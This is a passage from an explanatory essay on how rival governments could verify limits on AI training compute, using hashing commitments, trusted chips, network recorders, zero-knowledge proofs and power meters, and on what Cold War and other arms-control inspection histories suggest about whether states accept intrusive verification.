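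The developer would begin with a cryptographic commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string. Before training, the developer would hash its plan, data and starting weights and hand over the strings. If it later had to show part of this material to a checking system, the system could hash the material again and confirm that the developer hadn't replaced it.

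The developer can also prove that one document was in its training data without revealing the rest. It hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single string remains. To prove that a document was one of a billion, it needs to show only that document and about 30 hashes, since 2^30 is roughly a billion.

During training, the developer would hash the results of every step and link each hash to the one before it, so that it could not rewrite the record afterwards. But the record could be false from the start, so the other country also needs evidence from the machines.

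### Evidence from trusted chips

Some AI chips can already produce a signed report of which software they are running. Nvidia's H100 signs its report with a secret key installed at the factory, and an outsider who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature. The chip also has a "confidential computing" mode, which keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner.

Harack and colleagues think governments could introduce this method quickly on an important share of AI chips, because the feature already exists. But in April 2026 Ansari judged it suitable for small tasks on a single chip, not yet for a training run across thousands of chips. Researchers have also repeatedly found security flaws in SGX, an older Intel technology based on the same idea.

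Engineers could instead put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a sealed case. It would monitor everything entering and leaving the chip, count the operations, and destroy its secret keys if anybody opened the case. According to Ansari, the designers expect early versions to compromise on security, and strong physical protection could take several years to achieve.

These methods all require a government to trust whoever made the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for sale in China under US export controls. The regulator cited American experts and calls in Congress for chips that could report their location, but its announcement gave no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Even if the accusation was partly a bargaining move, a chip that reports to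 a foreign government is close to what the regulator said it feared. Washington would presumably have similar doubts about a Huawei chip.

Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so opening up the chip wouldn't settle the argument. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from MIRI, Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya recommends that AI researchers largely stop trying to build such electronics and let each side use its own equipment to check the other's.

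### Recording a data centre's traffic

Network recorders are one way to prove compliance without revealing secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing them on every data cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. Each recorder hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the country checking compliance, while the host country keeps the traffic itself. Later, the checking country picks some hashes at random, and the host must produce the matching traffic and show that the work it declared would have generated it.

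The host might worry that the recorder was secretly sending out more than hashes. A splitter made of fused glass fibres would give the host a copy of everything the recorder sent, so the host could calculate the hashes itself and compare. The splitter contains no chip, so both sides can inspect it fairly easily. Where the system needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the outcome.

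Hashing would not protect very short messages, because somebody could hash every likely message until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could make about 5 × 10^20 guesses a month. If each word had 1,000 likely possibilities, a six-word message would have 10^18 possibilities, and the chip could try them all within a month. A ten-word message would have 10^30, too many to try, so the designers recommend hashing longer stretches of text.

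So far the design has been tested only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Commercial devices already process traffic at that speed, so this may not be a serious obstacle. Storage is not a serious obstacle either. In the worst case, a site with 100,000 chips would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

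The harder problem is that AI systems don't always produce the same output twice, so the checkers have to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance could hide up to 40 megabits of data a second leaving a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips. At that rate, someone could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The design also assumes that the recorded cables are the only way out of the building, which guards and sensors would have to ensure.

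Cankaya and colleagues designed their recorder mainly for data centres that answer customers' questions. Recorders at the edge of a site can make it hard to move a secretly trained model out, but they don't show how much computation went into training it. To check the claim about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the two countries would also need recorders on the cables between the servers. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that recorders at the edge would add less than 0.01% to the cost of a data centre, but expects that recorders for the much heavier traffic inside would have to be introduced gradually.

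### Repeating random steps

Once the record is fixed, the other country can test it by asking for random steps to be repeated, as inspectors could at a data centre. About 3,000 repeats would probably catch a record in which 0.1% of the steps were false. Running them would take 1,000 chips about a week, if each did 10^15 operations a second at 40% of capacity. Random checks are much less likely to catch a record with only a few false steps, which is one reason to combine them with evidence from the network.

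The repeated steps may not match the originals exactly, because computers round numbers as they go and the order of addition can change the result. If a computer kept only three digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would come to 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) would come to 1,010. An AI chip adds many numbers at once and may not always add them in the same order.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that software can simulate a chip's rounding decisions during inference and reproduce its answers exactly. Training is more difficult. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang found in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that making training exactly repeatable slowed eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2% on a small model. For one common method of splitting a larger model across chips, exact repeatability would currently reduce communication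 speed by 64% to 89%, so engineers would have to write new software for it.

The developer must also keep enough of the record to restart from any step the other country might choose. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping the last 100 copies, or 81 terabytes, and recreating earlier ones from occasional snapshots.

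### A neutral place to reach the verdict

Harack and colleagues propose protecting the developer's secrets by repeating the steps in a neutral data centre that both countries would build, inspect and guard together. The developer would encrypt the material before sending it in, and only an agreed result would come out.

For the run in this example, the neutral data centre would:

1. check that the material for each chosen step matches the developer's earlier hashes;
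2. repeat the step and compare the outcome with the committed record and the recorded network traffic;
3. calculate the compute used by each step, and add up the total for the run;
4. report "compliant" if everything matches and the total is below 10^26.

The developer would have to let its most valuable secrets leave its building. The neutral site could end up handling secrets from every leading developer in both countries, and would be an obvious target for spies. Its location would also matter, because the host country might be able to seize it if the agreement broke down.

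Cankaya's system would keep the host's secret material inside the host's own data centre. Each country would bring computers it trusted into a sealed room there. Both sets would receive the same material and repeat the same work, and a result could leave the room only if both sets produced it. The other country's computers would still handle the host's secrets, so the host would have to be sure that nothing else could get out.

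A developer that couldn't produce material matching its hashes would fail the check outright, but if a repeated step gave the wrong result, the cause might be cheating, a broken chip or a software error. Cankaya warns that states could cheat more safely if they could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that an agreement would soon collapse if they treated every malfunction as cheating. As with human inspections, following up a false alarm could expose more than the original check.

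### Replacing the neutral site with a mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge proof could make the neutral data centre unnecessary. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use such proofs to enforce a compute limit throughout a training run. Each step's proof would update a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), where F(t) must not exceed F_max

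F(t) is the total compute after step t, f(t) is the compute used in that step, and F_max is the limit the developer committed to before training. In the example, the total rises by 8 × 10^19 with each step and ends at 8 × 10^25. If the total passed 10^26, the developer could no longer produce a valid proof.

The developer would repeat the chosen steps on its own chips and prove that a random sample of the calculations was correct. If 1% of the entries in a large table of results were wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would have only about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing all the errors. The proofs could be combined into a file of about 200 kilobytes.

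Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training roughly 500,000 times more expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think their approach would add only 2% to 10% to the developer's cost, largely because it proves only samples and leaves the rest of the work to ordinary chips. They expect a usable proof of concept within about 36 months.

Much of this is still a forecast. The paper lists 13 unsolved problems, and nobody has yet proved the learning part of a training step in the arithmetic the chips actually use, even for a model with a million parameters. If that can't be done, the method will need a redesign. It also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Many leading models depend on at least one of these, so the first working version might not apply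 to the runs governments most want to check.

### Other work on the same chips

Even a perfect proof that one run stayed under the threshold wouldn't show that the same chips had done nothing else. Power meters might help, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much. Their basic calculation is:

largest hidden computation = energy the checkers can't account for ÷ least energy per hidden operation

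The time available on the chips sets a second limit on how much work an operator could hide. This limit is expressed as a share of what the machine could do at full speed, and it can exceed 1 because simpler arithmetic runs faster. On Nvidia's A100 chips, it was 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter alone could not rule out a second workload as large as the machine's entire normal capacity. In a test that imitated a dishonest operator, the hidden share was at least 0.41. It fell to 0.059 when the checkers could repeat the declared work under the same conditions and had the most additional information the researchers considered.

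If the same shares held for newer chips, a large site could hide a great deal of computation. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second could do about 7.8 × 10^26 operations. A hidden share of 0.41 would be 3.2 × 10^26 operations, well above the limit in the example. A share of 0.059 would be 4.6 × 10^25, which is below that limit but more than four times the EU's threshold, so even the best result would be inadequate for an agreement with a limit that low.

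None of these methods would find a data centre that a government had never declared.

### How close the methods are

In 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated which kinds of agreement states could already verify, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
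| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" for data centres allows for difficult conditions, including fast improvement in algorithms, training spread over many sites and military use of the same technology, but it depends on governments making the effort. The methods described here had reached very different stages by late 2026.

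| Method | Stage reached | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitments | In everyday use on the internet | A complete system for frontier training runs |
| Repeating random samples | Research and small pilots | Exact repetition of training on thousands of chips |
| Confidential computing in existing chips | On sale | Support for whole clusters and security against states |
| New meters in chips, or processors beside them | Designs | Working prototypes, then years of production |
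| Network recorders | Simulation, with a pilot under way | Full-speed tests and recorders between servers |
| Neutral data centre | Proposal | A detailed plan that rivals would trust |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Design, with related methods working on smaller tasks | Proof of learning at a useful scale |
| Power meters | Measurements on one type of chip | Tests at large sites |

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Cankaya also wants a system that governments could add to existing data centres, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%.

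Practical tests are still small in scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which combines network recorders with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. It also notes that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test on two servers with eight H100s each. An independent team will try to break the system without showing Lucid its plans beforehand, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Tests like this should give better evidence of whether the methods can withstand a hostile government than another design on paper would.

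### What a series of verdicts could reveal

*ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for auditing banks' models, calculates that each pass-or-fail answer leaks at most one bit about the model and data behind it. If inspectors checked ten rules at 50 data centres every month for five years, the answers would add up to at most 30,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes, which is far too little to reconstruct a one-terabyte model.

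However, this calculation counts only the answers. A rival could also learn from the timing, number and location of the checks. Mark Daley warns in War on the Rocks that information on outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is, and that a rival could combine narrow reports with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. Improvements in AI's ability to do this kind of analysis would help a monitor spy as well as detect forbidden runs.

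This would reinforce the cycle in which a state that fears spying shares less, leading others to doubt its compliance and demand more access. Daley adds that domestic opponents of an agreement can prolong the cycle by citing that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.

Daley's response is a design requirement called "filterability", under which monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The requirement builds on *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, in which Vaynman called for "demonstrable control" over information. For example, a camera that could only take blurred pictures would be more acceptable than one whose operator merely promised not to zoom in. Vaynman also warned that the monitoring state might have to reveal how its equipment works to prove that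 it collects nothing extra.

The network recorder partly meets this requirement, because the host can see every message the recorder sends without knowing how it works inside. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) also helps. It describes a proof system for commercial AI services and lists what outsiders can still learn, including when the company changes its model, how long the model's hidden reasoning is and when there are outages. The system is designed to hide the total number of requests and which machine handled each one. Customers can already see much of the information that is still exposed, but a foreign intelligence service could collect it in one place.

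No one knows whether a whole monitoring system could meet Daley's standard. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but acknowledges that this doesn't show how a full system would perform against a state. Daley proposes that the technical body test for leaks from repeated checks and combined data, limit how long anyone can keep the records, and invite experts from both sides to try to defeat the system. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent for this work. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the nuclear test ban treaty, but AI researchers would have to work much faster.

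### The people outside the machine

Confidential verification would still require a good deal of physical intrusion. In Cankaya's system, cameras, sensors or guards would monitor the data centre continuously, and somebody would track who entered and what equipment they touched. Inspectors would sometimes remove components for examination. The rival might never see the model's weights, but it would know where the building was and have people or equipment inside it.

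How much a country must record also depends on the rule. A limit on compute requires only a record of the total used. But Cankaya thinks totals are too crude to catch covert development or use of AI, and would collect evidence that identifies each piece of AI work. The other country would still receive only hashes and verdicts, but the host would have to store far more sensitive material in case of a challenge, and a flaw in the system could expose much more.

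For armed forces that want to keep the location of their computers secret, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in shipping containers. Both sides could verify the containers before the owner moved them to an undisclosed location. The other country would then have to rely on the monitoring equipment inside, without knowing where the containers were.

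## Whether intrusive inspections have blocked arms control

Confidential verification would make checks less revealing, but that would help an AI agreement only if intrusiveness is what stops governments from signing. Coe and Vaynman think intrusiveness has been the main obstacle to arms control. They have good evidence that governments feared exposure, but in several of the failed negotiations at least one side also had other reasons to refuse.

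### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. The hardest part was underground testing, because the tremor from a small explosion can look like an earthquake. The Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought more than a few visits would amount to spying.

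In 1958 experts from both sides worked out what a network of monitoring stations could detect. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* reports that tremors the network couldn't identify might still lead to as many as 100 inspection requests a year. American officials wanted to sample about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, so they arrived at a quota of 20 visits (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The two sides then bargained over the number.

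| Date | Visits a year the US wanted | Visits a year Moscow would allow |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | None |

According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow withdrew its first offer in 1961, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev renewed the offer after the Cuban missile crisis, partly because of a misunderstanding. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept two to four visits. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Dean and his Soviet counterpart had talked without an interpreter.

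Kennedy was privately willing to consider six visits or even five, so the two sides were at one point only two or three visits apart. A simple calculation shows how much the difference mattered, assuming 100 unidentified tremors a year and inspectors who choose among them at random and recognise any test site they visit.

| Visits a year | Chance of finding a single secret test | Chance of finding at least one of five |
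|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites. Detection would still have been far from certain with seven visits, and three might have been enough to deter a government that feared being caught even once.

Khrushchev feared exposure, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions against spying while inspectors travelled to a site, but these did not address what inspectors might see once they arrived. In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections. The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where no inspectors were necessary. Underground testing then became routine.

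Coe and Vaynman's theory fits events up to this point well, but it fits what happened next less well. In July 1965 the US arms control agency advised that, because detection had improved, three inspections a year would now be as good as seven in 1963. In the simple calculation, this would be true if the number of unidentified tremors had fallen from 100 to about 43. The American technical requirement had therefore fallen to three, the number Khrushchev had once offered.

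There was still no agreement. Moscow had withdrawn its offer and now said that no inspections were needed. A history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) also records that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, still thought a complete ban would do more military harm than good. Two years earlier they had argued that American superiority required "an energetic test program in all environments", and more inspections could not have met that objection.

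### Who decides what is adequate

American officials had insisted that the number of visits was a scientific question. In an Eisenhower-era paper reproduced by ICAAD, they rejected a quota "based on a purely political decision" and said that any figure must follow from scientific facts and detection capabilities. Better seismology explains part of the later fall from 20 visits to seven. But scientists could only estimate how likely a given number of visits was to catch a secret test, and Kennedy had to decide what likelihood was sufficient.

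In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher follows the nuclear test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that the dominant American assumptions about verification made a stable agreement harder to reach. Her earlier dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, describes how people on each side used arguments about verification to promote the security policy they wanted.

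One such argument was about muffling nuclear tests. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavern weakens the tremor, but according to War on the Rocks, nobody knew how easily a cheat could dig the cavern, contain the explosion and hide the other signs. Opponents of a test ban assumed all this would be easy, while supporters assumed it would be hard.

Even without a cavern, the type of rock greatly affected how large a test could be hidden. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File*, the head of the arms control agency, William Foster, estimated that the Soviet Union could probably hide a test of one kiloton in granite, or ten to twenty kilotons in soft volcanic rock. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was about 15 kilotons. Foster's agency still argued in 1965 that any tests the United States missed would normally be small and would be unlikely to affect the strategic balance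 much.

The Joint Chiefs concluded from similar evidence that secret Soviet tests could shift the balance. They added that a few inspections would hardly help, since nobody would ask to inspect a test that nobody had detected. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, disagreed. He accepted that a ban carried some risk but thought the United States would be in more danger without one.

In a reply to Gallagher in their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic disputes about verification block agreements only because inspections are dangerous to the host. If inspections exposed nothing except whether the host was complying, both countries could adopt whatever level satisfied their most suspicious officials. This is a good answer about officials who wanted more certainty, but not about those who used uncertainty to argue against a ban they would have opposed anyway. The two groups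 are often hard to tell apart, as they would be in a dispute over hidden training runs.

### Iraq's palaces

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of a government that obstructed inspectors when it had no weapons to hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and sent inspectors to verify that it did. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, although it planned to restart them when sanctions ended.

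The inspectors had good reason to want access to Saddam's palaces, which were numerous and big enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, whose job had included concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him from assassination. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with the plotters.

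Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces or sites connected with the security office. Most senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested Saddam might be worried about his own safety.

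This is strong evidence about why Iraq resisted, but weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that, without the danger to Saddam, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with much stronger powers and did enter palaces, yet the United States invaded four months later. By then US leaders wanted a different government in Baghdad, and it isn't clear that any inspection could have changed their minds. Iraq also planned to rearm, so a clean inspection would have reassured the Americans only for as long as inspectors stayed.

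### Limits that needed no inspectors

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman think this was because battleships were easier for other countries to watch. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would notice it. In 1932 the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty did not think small excesses mattered.

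Armies and air forces were different because conscription gave a country millions of trained men who looked like civilians, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have helped, since Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War and both Britain and France thought it had worked. But Germany had accepted supervision as a defeated country, and Britain did not want the same treatment.

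The Admiralty admitted in private that some British war stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level" and that Britain's safety depended on keeping this secret. British ministers worried that friends as well as enemies would find out. In 1925 Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French that Britain could do little to keep that promise. A government whose AI industry was weaker than its allies believed might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

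The comparison between ships and armies is useful because the same governments were negotiating in the same period, but it is an imperfect test. France wanted to remain stronger than Germany on land and Germany wanted equality, a dispute that inspectors could not have settled. Hitler took Germany out of the disarmament talks in October 1933. Easy monitoring did not save the naval limits either, since Japan abandoned them in the mid-1930s although battleships were still easy to count.

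Coe and Vaynman find a similar pattern in the Cold War. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of bombers, missiles and missile defences on both sides, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also had doubts, because inspections might reveal the design of US warheads. One of them later said the inspections were "really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians".

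Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers and had no inspections. Negotiators limited launchers because American satellites could by then reliably count missile silos and submarines, but not the missiles themselves. This made the agreement possible, but SALT I did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see, and both countries went on to add more.

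Between 1964 and 1972, satellites improved and the Soviet Union caught up in missiles. A freeze in 1964 would have left it far behind, which was reason enough to refuse. Better satellites probably do more to explain why SALT I could do without inspectors than why Moscow wanted a deal.

### How Washington changed its mind about inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can accept very intrusive inspections. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites could not count them reliably.

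In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, as American officials had expected. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because a Soviet refusal made the United States look better. In 1962, Kennedy had similarly considered supporting a British test-ban plan and letting the Soviet Union take the blame for rejecting it.

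This tactic became risky once the Soviets started to agree. In April 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed highly intrusive verification to the American secretary of state, George Shultz. The chief Soviet negotiator pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors to stop at the factory gates, while his side would let them in. Some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs, but internal papers show that Gorbachev's advisers had seriously considered inspections.

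American officials had already begun to doubt the original plan for "anytime, anywhere" inspections. They worried that Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods, and the CIA recommended having no on-site inspections. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The United States dropped "anytime, anywhere" access, and in the last weeks of the talks it was still trying to keep some of its own sites off the inspection list.

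The final treaty allowed short-notice visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring outside one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was the same as that of the banned SS-20, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage without opening the container. About thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Moscow later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

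The scanner helped reduce the exposure, but Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how much exposure mattered. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the armed forces, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised Soviet divisions. The politicians outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

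Soviet bases held much the same secrets in 1986 as in 1983, but Gorbachev and his allies had decided that some of them protected generals from embarrassment and did little for the country's safety. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, draw the general lesson that a government's view of how much secrecy it needs can change. The limit on how much access a state will accept therefore depends partly on who estimates it, though Coe and Vaynman treat it as a fact about the state's security.

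### A challenge inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, looks like the best evidence against the claim that intrusive inspections deter states from joining a treaty. Any member has the right to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, yet 193 states have joined and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not.

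No member is known to have used that right. The convention's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection by a three-quarters vote, or 31 of its 41 members. NDU Press (2018) points out that the accused country could still refuse to let the inspectors in. The accuser would be embarrassed if the challenge failed and might face a challenge in return if it succeeded.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been reluctant to request challenge inspections, even of Syria, which joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Other members set up special investigations and suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but they never requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have not used these inspections against violators backed by a great power, and Russia backed Syria.

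Governments also weakened the right to demand challenge inspections before they accepted it. In 1984 the US Defense Department wanted inspectors to have "unimpeded" access to all military and government sites. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose something it could not accept, but the United States proposed it anyway. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in 1987, but by 1991 the United States was supporting a weaker version. The final text lets a host use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. US law goes further and allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

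The convention's membership is therefore good evidence that states will accept the routine inspections that take place every year at declared chemical plants. The American chemical industry supported these inspections, whereas drug companies opposed inspections for biological weapons. Membership is much weaker evidence that states will tolerate challenge inspections, since they may have signed only because they expected never to face one.

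Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an AI treaty to avoid this problem by making some inspections automatic. Unusual computing activity would trigger a visit, so no government would have to accuse another. This might well lead to more inspections. But a government that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention because it thought a challenge inspection unlikely would have to think harder about joining a treaty under which a false alarm could bring inspectors to its data centres.

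### What the treaty statistics can test

Case studies can show what officials feared, but not how often fear of inspections decided the result. The cases Coe and Vaynman studied are important because the arms races in them account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But they are not a random sample, since Coe and Vaynman chose them to cover different periods, weapons and countries.

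Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a larger collection, an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They compared agreements between two countries with agreements among many.

| Feature | Treaties between two countries | Treaties among many |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 95% | Not reported |
| An international body inspects | 4.9% | 47.4% |
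| Bans on interfering with satellites and other outside monitoring | All 10 in the database | None |
| Bans on concealment | All 7 in the database | None |

International bodies were also eight or nine times as likely as national inspectors to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals. These patterns suggest that the United States and China would inspect each other directly under a bilateral deal, while a global treaty would probably need an international agency.

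The numbers provide little evidence about whether inspections prevent agreement, a question Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside. They are also less solid than a count of 99 mechanisms might suggest, because several mechanisms can come from one treaty, and American and Soviet negotiators often reused terms from earlier agreements.

Political scientists have studied the related question of whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would have done without it. They argue that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. A deeper treaty gives states more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. If they are right, a treaty with many members and perfect compliance may have achieved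 very little.

In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer and colleagues found that providing for monitoring and enforcement did not reduce participation in treaties. They used data on more than 200 global environmental treaties to test the conclusion, reached by many scholars, that negotiators must choose between depth and participation. They separated depth into parts, including how specific the obligations were and whether the treaty provided for monitoring and enforcement. More specific obligations did reduce participation, while help for poorer members and procedures for settling disputes increased it.

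This is the best statistical evidence against the claimed tradeoff, but it may not apply to AI inspections. Monitoring under an environmental treaty often consists of government reports on pollution or fish catches, which few governments would expect a rival to use to plan an attack. The result still suggests that offering states something in return may matter more than making the monitoring as light as possible.

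All these studies have a deeper problem, selection bias, because they count treaties that exist and leave out negotiations that failed. Suppose governments negotiate over 50 treaties with light monitoring and 50 with intrusive inspections, and reach agreement on 30 of the first kind and 10 of the second. If all 40 treaties then attracted about 150 members each, a researcher would find no connection between inspections and membership, even though intrusive terms would have cut the chance of getting a treaty from 60% to 20%.

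Even a complete list of failed negotiations can make inspections look like a bigger obstacle to agreement than they are. Governments ask for the closest inspections when they are limiting the weapons they fear most. States are also least willing to give up those weapons, so the talks may fail for that reason rather than because of the inspections.

Comparing two attempts to limit the same weapons avoids some of this problem, and the main strength of Coe and Vaynman's Cold War cases is that they allow such comparisons. The freeze and SALT I concerned many of the same forces, and the INF talks failed and then succeeded. In both pairs, however, the politics changed along with the monitoring.

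### When rivals accept intrusive terms

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and asks why some have extensive inspections while others rely on little more than self-reporting. Vaynman's proposed explanation is uncertainty about the other side, especially after a change of leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest.

Two states that are confident they both want restraint may not bother with a formal agreement. If one then becomes less predictable, the other has reason to seek written rules and light monitoring as a hedge. Rivals that expect each other to cheat sign nothing, because even good inspections would only confirm the cheating they already expect. If they become less sure that the other side will cheat, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive inspections.

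Here is how this second path could work, using invented numbers. A deal is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without inspections but only 4 with them, because it finds out sooner. Accepting inspectors also exposes secrets, a further loss of 2 whether or not the rival cheats. If the state thinks there is a 90% chance that the rival will cheat, it expects to lose 17 without inspections and 4.6 with them, so it refuses the deal either way. If the chance falls to 50%, it still expects to lose 5 without inspections but to gain 1 with them.

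On this view, intrusive inspections made the INF Treaty possible. American officials could not tell whether Gorbachev really wanted limits. In September 1987 they were still arguing about it with President Reagan, and verification was their top unsettled issue. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers were trying to work out how Reagan's falling popularity and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections would affect American policy. Neither side had to trust the other, but both had some reason to think something had changed.

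Vaynman and Coe's earlier model and Vaynman's book are compatible. Rivals can find inspections too dangerous to accept in most years, yet refuse to sign without them in a few. But political upheaval is common and arms control is rare, so uncertainty alone can't be enough to produce an agreement. It is also hard to know in advance which upheavals will matter. Vaynman's argument is about averages, and an observer in 1985 could not have used it to predict that Gorbachev's arrival would lead to American inspectors in Votkinsk.

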